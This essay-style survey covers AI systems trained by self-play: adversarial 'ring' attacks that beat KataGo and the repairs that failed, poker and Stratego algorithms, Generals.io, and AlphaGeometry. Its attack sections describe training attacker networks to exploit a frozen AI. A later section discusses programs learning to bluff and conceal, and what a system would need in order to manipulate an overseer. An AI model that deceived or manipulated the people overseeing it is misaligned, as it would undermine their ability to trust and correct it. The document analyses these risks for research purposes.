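Noughts and crosses is a draw when both players play perfectly. A program that has equilibrium strategies for both sides, and plays each side equally often, can't lose on average to anyone. It doesn't need to know anything about its opponents, so it doesn't need human games. The guarantee is only against losing on average, and a program that studied a weak opponent's habits could do better against that opponent. The argument also requires two players with opposed interests. With a partner or several opponents, the best strategy can depend on what the others do.

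A real training run doesn't secure the guarantee, because the theorem requires that no improvement exists, while training stops when the copies no longer find improvements against each other. *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* (Wang, Gleave and colleagues, 2022) points out that idealised versions of self-play provably converge to a Nash equilibrium. One such version is fictitious play, in which each side repeatedly finds the best possible reply to the average of everything the other side has played so far. AlphaGo Zero's search finds better replies but not the best ones, and it trained on only the latest 500,000 games.

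Self-play can also leave parts of a game unexplored. A noughts-and-crosses learner that always opens in the centre gets little practice at answering a corner opening, because its copy never plays one. Adding random noise to its move choices helps, but it cannot cover a game as large as Go, which has around 10^172 possible positions. AlphaGo Zero's longest run played 29 million games of at most 722 moves, so it reached no more than about 2 × 10^10 positions. In all the others, the program relies on the network to generalise.

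Self-play can also cycle through strategies without improving. In rock-paper-scissors, a learner that always plays rock discovers paper, then scissors, then rock again, beating its previous version each time but never getting harder to beat. Some researchers had expected this problem to fade in games like Go as players get stronger. Wang and colleagues tested how vulnerable a very strong program was by training an opponent solely to beat it.

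### How a weak player beat KataGo

The researchers targeted KataGo, the strongest Go program available to the public, which learned by self-play much as AlphaZero did. They could run KataGo's network on any position but couldn't see its weights. They trained a new network, the attacker, from random weights by having it play a frozen copy of KataGo, and they trained it only on its own moves. When the attacker searched ahead, KataGo's network supplied the replies. To give the attacker a chance of winning early on, the researchers began with older, weaker versions of KataGo and moved to stronger ones as the attacker improved.

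The first attack won 99.9% of games against KataGo playing without search, after using 0.13% as much computation as KataGo's training. It exploited the computer scoring rule KataGo trained under, in which an area doesn't count as a player's while enemy stones remain in it, even hopeless ones. The attacker left such stones in KataGo's areas, and KataGo passed too early, which ended the game. The researchers blocked this with a hand-written rule about when KataGo may pass, and the attacker then lost 1,000 games out of 1,000.

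A second round of training produced an attack that lets KataGo build a large group of stones that closes into a ring, then surrounds the ring and captures it. Unlike the first attack, it has nothing to do with scoring. For most of the game KataGo estimates its chance of winning at over 99%, and the estimate often collapses only one move before the capture. This attacker won all 1,048 games against KataGo without search. Against KataGo with 4,096 simulations per move, which is well beyond the best human players, it won 95.7% of 1,052 games with the passing rule in place and 97.3% of 1,000 without it.

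More search helped KataGo a little. The attacker won 82% of 50 games when KataGo ran a million simulations per move and 72% of 50 when it ran ten million, which takes over an hour per move on high-end consumer hardware. The researchers estimated that training the attacker took about 14% as much computation as training KataGo.

Human amateurs can beat the attacker, because it plays badly in general, yet the attacker beats KataGo and KataGo beats professionals. This is the rock-paper-scissors pattern at a level of play where it should have disappeared. KataGo's record against strong players did not reveal the weakness.

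People can carry out the attack too. Kellin Pelrine, a co-author and Go expert, studied the attacker's games and then, without computer help, won more than 90% of his own against a top-ranked KataGo bot on KGS. He won even after giving the bot a nine-stone head start, which would normally make a professional unbeatable. Other Go programs share the weakness. The trained attacker won 6.1% of games against Leela Zero and 3.5% against ELF OpenGo, two superhuman programs it had never played, and people have used the method against several more.

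Kumar and Garrabrant expected that a faulty system with no knowledge of people would fail in ways unrelated to people, and KataGo's fault fits this. No human player would make the mistake, which is probably why nobody had noticed it in years of heavy public use.

### Repairs that didn't hold

In December 2022, KataGo's developers began starting 0.08% of its self-play games from positions in which the ring attack was already under way. By May 2023 the original attacker had almost stopped winning. Wang and colleagues then trained it further against the repaired program, and it won again with a slightly different ring.

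Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024), in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, tested that repair on later versions of KataGo and tried two others. In each case they trained new attackers against the repaired program.

| Repair | New attack | Simulations per move by the defender | Attacker's wins |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ring positions in training, May 2023 | Ring | 4,096 | 47% |
| The same, December 2023 | Ring | 4,096 | 65% |
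| The same, December 2023 | "Gift" | 512 | 91% |
| The same, May 2024 | Larger ring | 65,536 | 56% |
| Nine rounds of attack and repair | Ring with a small interior | 65,536 | 42% |
| Nine rounds of attack and repair | Long ring | 512 | 81% |
| Different network design | Ring with small groups inside | 65,536 | 78% |

The "gift" attack exploits a new kind of mistake. KataGo needlessly gives up two stones as if it could then capture one back, but the rule against repeating an earlier position forbids the recapture. KataGo makes this mistake even though its input marks moves that are illegal for this reason.

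The nine rounds came closest to a real defence. In each round, the researchers trained KataGo until it beat the current attacker, with 18% of its games against that attacker and the rest against itself. They then trained the attacker until it won again or used up its computing budget. The final version of KataGo beat every earlier attacker most of the time. The long-ring attacker, which had not trained against the intermediate versions and took less than 5% as much computation to train as the defender, still won 81% of games when KataGo ran 512 simulations. It won only 4% when KataGo ran 4,096, so the repair made attacks harder. Computation is the obstacle to more rounds, because finding the attacks took 18 times as much as defending against them.

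The last repair tested a suggestion by KataGo's lead developer that the fault came from convolution and its small pattern detectors. On this account, the network learns a local way of judging whether a group is safe, which fails on very large groups. Tseng and colleagues trained a Go program from scratch with a vision transformer, which can relate any part of the board to any other directly. The program reached the level of top human players and won two of three games against professionals, but it had the same weakness.

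Tseng and colleagues think self-play itself is a likely remaining cause, though they can't rule out a more general weakness of neural networks. If both copies misjudge rings in the same way, neither tries to capture one, so the error never leads to a loss and training never corrects it. They suggest training against a varied population of opponents, or using methods designed to approach a Nash equilibrium, some of which come from poker.

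### How current programs learn, and whether human games help

According to its 2025 release notes, KataGo still improves mainly by self-play on computers lent by volunteers. It adds several things to the AlphaZero method. Its network also learns to predict the opponent's next move and who will own each point at the end of the game, which speeds up training. One of its hand-made inputs marks stones that can be captured in a ladder, a tactic that AlphaGo Zero was slow to learn. With these changes, KataGo overtook ELF OpenGo and Leela Zero after 513 GPU-days of training. By 2022 it had used more than 15,000 GPU-days.

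In 2026 KataGo moved to transformer networks. AI Sensei's *Transformers are here* describes them as significantly stronger at essentially the same speed, with fewer misreadings of complicated fights. That is a gain in ordinary strength, and the vision transformer experiment is a reason not to assume that the new networks also remove the ring weakness.

KataGo's lead over people in ordinary play also has limits. In July 2026 Shin Jin-seo, the world's top-ranked player, beat it 2–1 with a two-stone head start, according to 信報財經新聞's *AI大戰丨圍棋世一逆轉擊敗AI KataGo 奪逾百萬獎金* (2026). In the deciding game Shin had five hours, while KataGo had 20 seconds per move. That game had no big fight in the middle and did not resemble a ring attack. Shin won by keeping enough of his early advantage.

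In chess, Leela Chess Zero follows AlphaZero's approach and also uses a transformer. Stockfish, which AlphaZero beat, has kept its fast search but replaced its hand-written evaluation with a small neural network trained largely on data from Leela's self-play.

Human games no longer seem necessary for strong play in either game, but they still give a network a faster start and are better training data for predicting what people will do. The human contribution that has most helped KataGo resist attack is a small set of starting positions, used in a few tenths of a percent of its games by 2023. Its developers wrote some of them by hand, and online players found others by looking for rings that KataGo still misjudged.

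## Self-play in games with hidden information

Tseng and colleagues suggested that Go programs might resist attack better if trained with methods from poker. Poker researchers needed their own methods because each player has information hidden from the others. The AlphaZero loop can't handle hidden information, even in a game simple enough to solve by hand.

### Why the AlphaZero loop breaks

In one betting game, the pot starts with 2 chips. Ann draws a card that is equally likely to be a winner or a loser, and only she looks at it. She can check, which means showing the card at once. She then takes the pot if the card is a winner, and Bob takes it if not. Or she can bet 2 chips. Bob can then fold, which gives Ann the pot, or call by adding 2 chips of his own, and then Ann shows her card.

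Suppose Ann bets. If Bob calls, he loses 2 chips when she has a winner and gains 4 when she is bluffing, so the value of calling depends on how often she bluffs. If she never bluffs, he loses 2 chips every time he calls. If she bets with every card, he gains 1 chip per call on average. AlphaZero's network gives every position one value, but the value of Bob's position depends on what Ann would have done with the other card, which he can't see.

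Good play here also has to be random, whereas AlphaZero's training pushes the network towards one best move. If Ann never bluffs, Bob should fold to every bet, and she averages 1 chip per hand. If she always bets, Bob should always call, and she also averages 1. But if she bets with every winning hand and half of her losing hands, a third of her bets are bluffs, Bob does equally well by calling or folding, and she averages 1.5 chips.

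Bob protects himself best by calling half the time. If he called less often, Ann would gain by bluffing with every losing hand, and if he called more often, she would gain by never bluffing. His strategy and Ann's form a Nash equilibrium, so the minimax guarantee applies.

### Regret matching by hand

Regret matching, which the economists Sergiu Hart and Andreu Mas-Colell published in 2000, finds such mixtures by keeping a running total, called regret, for each action. After each round, the learner works out how much better or worse each action would have done than the one it took, and adds the difference to that action's total. In the next round, it chooses among the actions with positive totals, with probabilities proportional to those totals. If no total is positive, it chooses at random.

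Here are four rounds of rock-paper-scissors, with 1 for a win and −1 for a loss.

| Round | Learner | Opponent | Result | Regret totals (rock, paper, scissors) | Next probabilities |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Rock | Paper | −1 | 0, 1, 2 | 0, 1/3, 2/3 |
| 2 | Scissors | Rock | −1 | 1, 3, 2 | 1/6, 1/2, 1/3 |
| 3 | Paper | Scissors | −1 | 3, 3, 3 | 1/3, 1/3, 1/3 |
| 4 | Rock | Scissors | +1 | 3, 1, 2 | 1/2, 1/6, 1/3 |

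In round 1, paper would have drawn, which is 1 better than losing, and scissors would have won, which is 2 better. After round 3 the learner reaches the equilibrium, where it plays each move with probability one third, but after round 4 it moves away again. The current probabilities can keep swinging, but the learner's average strategy over all rounds settles. In this game, the expected regret per round after T rounds is at most about 3.46/√T, or 0.035 after 10,000 rounds. When two opposed players both use the method, their average strategies approach a Nash equilibrium. The cycling that can keep ordinary self-play from settling therefore does no harm here, as long as the program keeps the average.

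Poker involves many decisions in a row. Counterfactual regret minimisation, which Martin Zinkevich and colleagues introduced in 2007, extends the method by keeping separate regret totals for every information set, a group of situations that the player can't tell apart. When Bob faces a bet, he is in one information set that contains two situations, one where Ann has a winner and one where she doesn't. In each round, the regret for action a in information set I grows by

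r(I, a) = Σ_h π₋ᵢ(h) · [u(h, a) − u(h)]

The sum runs over the situations h in the set. The player's payoff is u(h, a) after taking action a and u(h) when following the current strategy. The weight π₋ᵢ(h) is the probability that luck and the opponent's choices lead to h, leaving out the player's own choices. The calculation is called "counterfactual" because it supposes that the player was trying to reach h.

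Suppose Ann and Bob both begin by choosing at random. Ann bets with a winner in a quarter of deals and with a loser in another quarter. Calling is worth ¼ × (−2) + ¼ × 4 = 0.5 to Bob, folding is worth 0, and his current strategy of doing each half the time is worth 0.25. His regret is 0.25 for calling and −0.25 for folding, so in the next round he always calls. Ann's bluffs then always lose, and she stops bluffing. Calling is now a mistake, so Bob's regret for folding grows until he folds more often and bluffing becomes profitable again. Their average strategies approach the equilibrium, in which Ann bluffs with half of her losers and Bob calls half of her bets.

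### Four poker programs

A table of regrets is practical for Ann and Bob's game but not for no-limit Texas hold'em, in which players can bet any amount up to all their chips. *Mastering the Game of Stratego with Model-Free Multiagent Reinforcement Learning* (2022) gives the size of the no-limit hold'em game tree as about 10^164 nodes. The four best-known poker programs all combine regret minimisation with search, and none learned from records of human games. They differ mainly in how they reduce the game to a manageable size.

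DeepStack, a poker program that Moravčík, Schmid and colleagues published in 2017, works out a new strategy at every decision. It tracks a range for each player, meaning the probability that the player holds each possible hand. It searches only a few actions ahead, then uses neural networks to estimate the value of every hand from both ranges. The ranges matter because a hand's value depends on what each player is likely to hold. The researchers trained the networks on millions of randomly generated situations that they had solved with counterfactual regret minimisation.

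Libratus, by Noam Brown and Tuomas Sandholm of Carnegie Mellon University, first used self-play to solve a simplified version of the whole game that treated similar poker hands and bet sizes as the same. During play, it solved the later part of each hand again in finer detail. Overnight, it calculated better responses to bet sizes that its opponents had used but its simplified game lacked. Human play during the match therefore influenced only which parts of the game Libratus studied.

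Pluribus, which Brown and Sandholm published in 2019, plays six-player poker, where the two-player guarantee no longer holds. In a two-player game an opponent's mistake can only help you, but with six players it can help another opponent at your expense. The players might also each choose a good equilibrium and still end up with a bad combination. For example, if several people around a circular pond each want to stand as far as possible from the others, any evenly spaced arrangement is an equilibrium, but if each person picks a different arrangement, they won't end up evenly spaced. Pluribus still uses much the same methods as the two-player systems, and the evidence that they work with six players is Pluribus's results.

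ReBeL, which Brown and colleagues at Facebook AI published in 2020, is the closest of the four to AlphaZero. It replaces AlphaZero's board position with a "public belief state", which combines everything both players can see with the probabilities of their hidden cards. A network learns the values of these states through self-play, and a search based on regret minimisation improves the choice of moves. In two-player zero-sum games, the method provably approaches a Nash equilibrium.

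The table gives win rates in thousandths of a big blind per hand. The big blind is the larger of the two forced bets that start a hand. A player who folded every hand of the two-player game would lose 750.

| Program | Human opponents | Hands | Win rate | Statistical significance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepStack | 33 professionals, one at a time | 44,852 | 492 | More than 4 standard deviations above zero |
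| Libratus | 4 top specialists in the two-player game | 120,000 | 147 | p = 0.0002 |
| Pluribus | 13 professionals, five at a time | 10,000 | 48 | p = 0.028, after correcting for some of the luck |
| ReBeL | Dong Kim, who had also played Libratus | 7,500 | 165 | About 2.4 standard errors above zero |

DeepStack won by the largest margin, but most of its opponents were not specialists in the two-player game, so Libratus's result is stronger evidence of superhuman play. The Pluribus and ReBeL results are positive but much less certain.

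Similar ideas have since spread to other games. *Student of Games* (2021) describes a single algorithm that plays chess, Go, poker and Scotland Yard, a board game about chasing a fugitive. Zhang and Sandholm (2026) present Obscuro, the first superhuman program for Fog of War chess, in which players can't see most of their opponent's pieces.

### Stratego and the cost of secrets

Range-based methods need more computation as the number of possible secrets grows. A player in Texas hold'em has one of 1,326 possible hands. In the board game Stratego, each player secretly arranges 40 pieces and learns the type of an enemy piece only when it fights one of their own. *Scalable Decision Making for Games of Imperfect Information* (Sokota, Vinitsky and colleagues, 2025) gives the number of possible arrangements as more than 10^33, far too many to assign a value to each.

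DeepMind's DeepNash, from 2022, gave up search altogether. Its training method, regularised Nash dynamics, deals with cycling by changing the reward. The program takes some reference strategy, π_ref, and replaces the reward r for an action a with

r − η log(π(a) / π_ref(a))

where π(a) is the probability that the learner gives to the action and η is a small constant. (The full version also adds the opponent's penalty to the learner's reward, so that one side's gain is still the other's loss.) In rock-paper-scissors, suppose the reference is one third each, η is 0.2, and the learner has drifted to playing rock 80% of the time and the other two moves 10% each. Playing rock now costs it about 0.18, and playing either of the others earns a bonus of about 0.24. This pulls the learner back, so it spirals inwards and doesn't circle for ever.

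The learner settles at the equilibrium of the altered game, which differs slightly from that of the original game. DeepNash therefore uses that solution as its new reference and starts again, in the three-step cycle that Physics Today's *AI researchers solve game theory behind Stratego* describes. Repeating the cycle brings the strategy closer to an equilibrium of the original game.

*Mastering Stratego, the classic game of imperfect information* (Perolat, De Vylder and colleagues, 2022) reports that DeepNash won 84% of its games against expert players on the online games site Gravon, where it reached an all-time top-three rank, and at least 97% against the best earlier programs. Sokota and colleagues are sceptical of the result against humans. It comes from 42 wins in 50 games, and by 2022 most strong players had left Gravon, whose final ranking for that year lists only 25 people. The opponents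 also didn't know they were playing a program with a fixed strategy, so they had no reason to look for a weakness and use it repeatedly. At the 2023 world championship, DeepNash won 19 demonstration games and lost 9, and it lost to most of the highest-ranked players it met.

Sokota and colleagues' program, Ataraxos, started from random weights and used no human games. Its two networks learn together by self-play. The setup network places the 40 pieces one at a time, choosing each one based on those already placed. The move network then plays the game, and the result trains both networks. As in DeepNash, a penalty discourages the program from drifting too far from a reference strategy, which here is random play. The penalty and the program's updates both start large and shrink during training. When the researchers reduced the penalty too quickly, the program improved fast at first, then became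 predictable and stopped learning.

Ataraxos also brought search back to Stratego. A third network, trained on finished self-play games in which the true pieces are known, predicts the opponent's hidden pieces. Before each move, the program uses these predictions to sample possible arrangements. It plays out each candidate move from the sampled arrangements, up to 40 moves ahead, with the move network playing both sides, and averages the predicted results to evaluate the move. It then makes one more training-style update to its move probabilities, for that position alone, and picks a move at random according to the updated probabilities. The whole process takes about 1.3 seconds.

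Search raised the program's rating from 2,095 to 2,218, equivalent to scoring about 67% against the version without search. This gain depended on a penalty for departing from the move network. When the researchers removed the penalty, the rating fell to 1,733 because search then exploited the program's own habits, which other opponents don't share. KataGo's trouble with ring attacks came from a similar dependence on its own style of play.

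The main test of Ataraxos was a 20-game series against Pim Niemeijer, a four-time world champion. A veteran of every championship since 1997 called him the best player ever. Niemeijer knew that Ataraxos wouldn't adapt to him, had three weeks to find a weakness, and would be paid for each win or draw. Ataraxos won 15 games, drew 4 and lost 1. It then won 38 of 40 games against visitors at the 2025 world championship. These results are much better evidence of strength than there was for DeepNash. However, a 20-game series is a weaker test for hidden faults than training an attacker, the method that found KataGo's.

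Training Ataraxos cost less than $8,000, compared with an estimated $3 million to $4.5 million for DeepNash. Ataraxos played about 160 million games against itself and DeepNash about 5.5 billion, so the saving came from learning more per game as well as from faster code. The researchers also built a version for Barrage, a form of Stratego with 8 pieces per player, and it beat three of the four top-ranked players.

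### Generals.io and the value of human help

Ataraxos surprised people in the field by using a fairly ordinary kind of reinforcement learning. MIT's *In game theory, generalists sometimes win out over specialists* describes a long-held assumption that algorithms based on game theory would easily beat general-purpose ones at games with hidden information. The online strategy game Generals.io is a useful test because the same lead researcher built one agent with a lot of extra help and another with very little.

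In Generals.io, each player starts with one base, the general, on a grid of up to 23 by 23 squares. Armies grow with time and territory, players see only the squares next to their own, and a player wins by capturing the enemy's general. Straka (2026), in *Superhuman Generals.io agent from self-play reinforcement learning*, describes the first agent, which he built for his master's thesis. It first learned to imitate 16,320 human games that each included at least one strong player. Reinforcement learning then improved it but made it extremely aggressive, so players who knew how to defend could beat it.

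Straka added two remedies. One was reward shaping, which rewarded the agent for gaining more land, armies and castles than its opponent. The other was a pool of three earlier versions of the agent to play against, so that it couldn't specialise in beating its latest version. The agent reached the top 25 of the public rankings and won 54.8% of its games against Human.exe, the best hand-written program.

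In *Superhuman AI for Generals.io Using Self-Play Reinforcement Learning* (2026), Straka, Lisý and Schmid dropped the human games, the reward shaping and the opponent pool. The new agent started from random weights, played only against its current self and received +1 for a win and −1 for a loss. This was feasible because they had rewritten the game to run on graphics chips, each of which can simulate more than 40 million turns per second. Training took seven days on four chips and about 260 billion steps, compared with 143 million steps for the first agent.

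The designers still gave the agent some help. An untrained agent playing at random on a full-size board almost never finds the enemy general, so it has nothing to learn from. The designers started with the generals 2 to 6 squares apart and increased the distance in five stages, moving on when the agent won at least 60% of its games against a random player. They also chose which facts about the past the network could see, such as the position of the enemy general once the agent had found it.

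Over two months the agent came first in all ten weekly rankings and won 946 of 1,147 rated games. Straka and colleagues report that it beat the two strongest human players 189–67 and 32–18, or 221–85 in total. In his account, Straka gives an earlier count of 199–70. By the time he wrote it, other people had built on the published code and the agent had fallen to second place.

Reward shaping did speed up early training. In a controlled comparison, agents with reward shaping were 150 rating points ahead of agents without it after 24 hours of training on one chip. After 48 hours the lead was 90 points, and the best agent without shaping had overtaken two of the four with it. The final agent trained on roughly ten times as much experience, and the researchers suspect that the advantage keeps shrinking. Hand-written rewards also saved a great deal of computation in OpenAI Five.

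### Bluffing without human data

All of these programs learned to mislead their opponents without needing examples of people doing it. Perolat and colleagues describe a game in which DeepNash used a Scout, one of the weakest pieces, to chase a human player's Colonel as if the Scout were a much stronger piece. The player decided the unknown piece was probably the Marshal, the highest rank, and sent a Spy to ambush it. The player lost the Spy, the only piece that can beat a Marshal by attacking it. DeepNash also varied its starting arrangements so that opponents couldn't spot patterns.

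Ataraxos developed its own style of deception. Players told Sokota and colleagues that its pieces were unusually hard to identify from their movements. It used some common bluffs less often than people do, and it used others that people consider too risky. One would expect this from a program that learned by playing itself, since copying people would have given it their preferences too.

The game between Ann and Bob shows why. Ann's bluffing rate depends on the sizes of the pot and the bet, so she doesn't need to know whether Bob is nervous or proud, or even whether he is a person. Her bluffing works even if Bob knows exactly how often she does it, because he still can't tell which bets are bluffs. In *This game-playing AI is the new champ at Stratego* (Zewe, 2026), one of the Stratego researchers explains that the more a player bluffs, the less each bluff is worth. At equilibrium, the gain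 from bluffing more often balances the loss in value of each bluff.

Systems trained by self-play in these games learn to conceal information even though no one has shown them how. This weakens one version of the safety motive for avoiding human data, the hope that a system will never learn concealment without human examples. Self-play produces concealment wherever it helps a player win, which means wherever players have secrets and opposed interests. It can also work on people, as when DeepNash's bluff fooled an experienced player even though the system had no information about human psychology. A developer who wants a system without this skill should consider the training environment as well as the training data.

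Bluffing in Stratego takes much less knowledge than deceiving people in general. Ataraxos models what its opponent might be hiding as a list of likely pieces. It learned the list from copies of itself, so the list doesn't describe how people in particular arrange their pieces. Similarly, Straka and colleagues found that one part of the Generals.io agent's network seems to track where the enemy general is hidden. After the two sides had met but before the agent had seen the general, this part focused on the correct block of nine squares on 32% of turns, compared with 1.6% for a random guess. The researchers haven't shown that the agent relies on this part, and even if it does, the part tracks a location on a map, not a person's beliefs.

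To manipulate an overseer, a system would also need to know that someone is watching, what that person believes and wants, and which of its actions could change those beliefs or wants. A program can't learn these things from the rules of poker or Stratego, and these programs have no way to act outside the game. Ataraxos didn't even adapt to Niemeijer over 20 games, because it was trained to be hard for anyone to beat, not to exploit one person's weaknesses.

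These programs learn to hide their intentions, a general skill that would become more dangerous if combined with knowledge of people. A system that learned this skill through self-play and was later trained on human text might apply it to people. None of the experiments here tested that combination. They also can't show whether a network trained against people for long enough would develop a model of human minds, because the programs played people only after training had finished. Such a model would be useful because people make predictable mistakes that copies of the network do not.

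## Generating theorems with a symbolic engine

Geometry has no opponent to supply problems at the right level, and few human proofs exist in a form that a program can check, so there is little to imitate. Trinh, Wu and colleagues (2024) avoided both obstacles in *Solving olympiad geometry without human demonstrations* by having a program write both the theorems and their proofs. Their system, DeepMind's AlphaGeometry, pairs a neural network with a symbolic engine, which derives new statements by applying fixed logical rules.

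### From a random figure to a training example

The generator starts by drawing a random figure, adding one object at a time from a list of constructions that people wrote, such as a triangle, a midpoint or the centre of a circle. This order prevents contradictions because each new point has to fit the existing figure. The generator takes no figures from textbooks or competitions.

The engine then derives everything it can about the figure. One part applies geometric rules of the form "if these statements hold, so does this one". The other does algebra, treating equalities between angles, lengths or ratios as linear equations. Suppose four lengths satisfy a : b = b : c and d : c = a : d. Taking logarithms gives log a + log c = 2 log b and log a + log c = 2 log d, so b = d. The engine alternates between the two parts until neither produces anything new. This takes between a few seconds and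 a few minutes.

Every statement the engine derives is a theorem, but most of the figure is usually irrelevant to it. The program therefore traces each statement back through its derivation and keeps only the premises used there. It then deletes points and reruns the engine to see whether the statement still follows.

Some of the remaining premises may describe points that the conclusion doesn't mention. The program moves those constructions from the problem into the proof, where they become auxiliary constructions, the extra points or lines that a solver has to think of. Finding them is often the hardest part of olympiad geometry, since there is no limit to what a solver could add. An engine that only derives facts about the existing figure can't produce them.

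The theorem that an isosceles triangle has equal base angles shows the whole process. Suppose the generator draws a triangle ABC with AB = AC, the midpoint D of BC, and a point E where the perpendicular from B meets AC. The engine can then argue as follows:

1. AB = AC, BD = DC, and the triangles ABD and ACD share the side AD, so their angles match and ∠ABD = ∠DCA.
2. B, D and C lie on one line, so ∠ABC = ∠BCA.

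Neither step uses E, so the program deletes it. The proof needs D, but the conclusion involves only A, B and C, so the program moves D into the proof. The training example then has the premises "triangle ABC, AB = AC", the conclusion "∠ABC = ∠BCA", and a proof that begins "construct D as the midpoint of BC". The engine can also show from the same figure that AD is perpendicular to BC. That conclusion involves D, so D stays in the problem and the example has no auxiliary construction.

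Trinh and colleagues drew nearly a billion random figures and ran the process on 100,000 processors for 72 hours, or about 820 processor-years. This produced roughly 500 million examples. Removing duplicates left 100 million, of which only 9 million included an auxiliary construction.

### The model suggests and the engine proves

The network was a small language model with 151 million randomly initialized weights and a vocabulary of 757 entries. It was trained on no ordinary English. It learned to predict the next symbol in all 100 million examples, then trained further on the 9 million with auxiliary constructions. By the strict definition, this is training from scratch. The engine's rules and the list of constructions did supply a good deal of human knowledge about geometry, but almost none about people.

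To solve a new problem, AlphaGeometry runs the engine first. If the engine can't find a proof, the model generates one construction from the problem statement, and the engine tries again with that construction added to the figure. On the isosceles problem, the engine finds a proof after the model's first construction, the midpoint D. On harder problems, the program keeps the 512 most promising sequences of constructions, uses the model to generate 32 continuations of each, and repeats this up to 16 times. A useless construction wastes time but can't make a proof wrong, because the engine does all the proving.

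Trinh and colleagues tested the system on 30 geometry problems from the International Mathematical Olympiad (IMO), the main world contest for school students. These were the IMO geometry problems since 2000 that their formal language could express.

| Method | Problems solved, out of 30 |
|---|---|
| GPT-4, a general language model, writing full proofs | 0 |
| Engine with geometric rules only | 7 |
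| Wu's method, which uses algebra alone | 10 |
| Full engine, with rules and algebra | 14 |
| Full engine, with GPT-4 suggesting points | 15 |
| Full engine, with human-designed rules for adding points | 18 |
| AlphaGeometry | 25 |
| AlphaGeometry, trained only on the 9 million auxiliary examples | 21 |
| AlphaGeometry, without the extra training on those examples | 23 |
| Average IMO silver medallist | 22.9 |
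| Average IMO gold medallist | 25.9 |

The comparison with people is approximate, since medallists read the problems in ordinary language and can earn partial marks. In the ablations, training on proofs that needed no extra points still helped the model suggest points, probably because it learned what the engine could prove alone. The system still solved 21 problems with a fifth of the training data, and also 21 with 8 lines of search instead of 512.

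### AlphaGeometry 2

*Gold-medalist Performance in Solving Olympiad Geometry with AlphaGeometry2* (Chervonyi, Trinh and colleagues, 2025) kept AlphaGeometry's method and improved nearly every part of it. AlphaGeometry's language had nine kinds of statement, such as "these two lengths are equal" or "these four points lie on a circle". The new language can also describe moving points, sums of angles or distances, and questions that ask for a value. This raised the share of 2000–2024 IMO geometry problems that the system could express from 66% to 88%.

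The new engine is more than 300 times faster, cutting the average time on 25 hard problems from about 1,180 seconds to 3.4 seconds. It can also handle two names for the same point. Suppose the task is to show that X, where two lines meet, lies on a certain circle. The model can suggest a new point X′ where the first line meets the circle. If the engine shows that X′ is also on the second line, then X and X′ are the same point and the proof is done.

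The training set grew to about 300 million theorems from figures up to twice as large as before. Half of the theorems needed auxiliary constructions, up from 9%. Several search processes now run in parallel and share any facts they prove.

AlphaGeometry 2 solved 42 of the 50 problems in the expanded test. The first version solved 27, the new engine alone 16, and the average gold medallist 40.9. AlphaGeometry 2 took 30 seconds to solve the geometry problem at the 2024 IMO, where AlphaProof, DeepMind's system for the proof assistant Lean, attempted the rest. *An Open Recipe for IMO Gold* (2026) reports that the two together finished one point below the gold cutoff. DeepMind needed a separate geometry system because Lean's library lacked the concepts to state many of these problems, according to *Olympiad-level formal mathematical reasoning with reinforcement learning*.

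The full system was no longer free of human text. Chervonyi and colleagues trained some of its models from random weights, but started others from Gemini models pretrained on public mathematics datasets. The pretraining seems to have added little by itself. A pretrained model with 3.3 billion weights started with lower error than one trained from scratch, but their errors converged and they solved the same number of IMO problems. Combining the two still helped, because they suggested slightly different points. Chervonyi and colleagues list a score of 38 for a version with the "AG1 setup", their name elsewhere for training from scratch. If the label means the same there, the version without human text fell a little short of the average gold medallist.

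General language models have since caught up. In 2025, Google's Gemini Deep Think and an experimental OpenAI model reached gold-medal level at the IMO with proofs in ordinary language. Geometry systems trained without human data are now interesting mainly for their methods.

### How much credit the learned model deserves

The isosceles theorem can be proved with coordinates, without a midpoint. If B is at (0, 0), C at (2, 0) and A at (x, y), then AB = AC means that x² + y² = (x − 2)² + y², which simplifies to 4(x − 1) = 0. The tangents of the base angles are y/x and y/(2 − x), which are equal when 2y(1 − x) = 0. Since 2y(1 − x) is −y/2 times 4(x − 1), the second equation holds whenever the first does.

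Wu's method, which Wu Wen-Tsün published in 1978, does this kind of calculation systematically. It turns a theorem's premises and conclusion into polynomials and checks whether the conclusion follows. It needs no training or inspired constructions, but its proofs are hard for people to read.

Sinha, Prabhu and colleagues (2024), in *Wu's Method can Boost Symbolic AI to Rival Silver Medalists*, reran Wu's method on the 30 problems and solved 15, where Trinh and colleagues had reported 10. They couldn't translate four of the problems into the software they used. On a laptop, 14 of the 15 took under five seconds. Running Wu's method alongside AlphaGeometry's engine, with no neural network, solved 21. AlphaGeometry had failed on two of the problems that Wu's method solved, so the two systems together solved 27.

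In *Gold-Medal-Level Olympiad Geometry Solving with Efficient Heuristic Auxiliary Constructions*, Duan, Liang and colleagues (2025) replaced the language model with random choice. Their program adds up to six random points, runs the engine, and starts again if that fails, for up to 4,096 attempts. It solved 25 of the 30 problems, the same number as AlphaGeometry, without a GPU.

Their solver, HAGeo, then replaces most of the randomness with a rule of thumb familiar to geometers. A new point is promising if it lies on more lines or circles than its construction guarantees. For example, a point where three lines happen to cross is worth adding. The program can find such coincidences by calculating coordinates. HAGeo solved 28 of the 30 problems.

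Duan and colleagues also built a test of 409 olympiad problems with human difficulty ratings. AlphaGeometry solved 43%, the random-point method 50% and HAGeo 64%. To fit a time limit on one machine, they cut AlphaGeometry's search from 512 lines to 16, which surely reduced the number of problems it solved. On the 65 hardest problems, HAGeo solved six and the other two methods solved two each.

These results don't show that the learned model was useless, because some of the difference comes from the engines. Duan and colleagues ran AlphaGeometry's model with its original engine, while their own engine is about 20 times faster and, unlike the original, can handle two names for one point. The table above gives a fairer comparison because several of its methods shared one engine. There the learned model helped solve 11 more problems and human-designed rules helped solve four more, but those rules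 were fixed templates, much cruder than HAGeo's.

In AlphaGeometry 2, one of the models helped solve 27 of the 50 problems after only 250 training steps. When the system used only a model's most likely answer, without search, it solved two of the 26 problems that need extra points in the diagram. With 32 varied answers, it solved nine. This suggests that a model's best guess is rarely right and that much of the benefit comes from testing many reasonable guesses with a fast engine.

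The most plausible reading is that the engine and the search are mainly responsible for solving problems of this difficulty, and the model shortens the search. Marcus raised a similar objection about AlphaGo Zero's tree search. Anyone who claims that a model learned geometry from synthetic data should report how well random suggestions do with the same engine and the same amount of compute.

Outsiders also have trouble checking such claims. Li, Bi and colleagues (2026) note in *Euclid-Omni* that no IMO-level geometry system had released its data-generation pipeline or training data.

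### Growing theorems from a library

Plane geometry suits this method because the engine can derive everything its rules imply about a figure and then stop. In most of mathematics there are infinitely many consequences to derive, and a program that derives them at random produces mostly useless theorems. Researchers working on formal proof have therefore started from libraries of human-written theorems.

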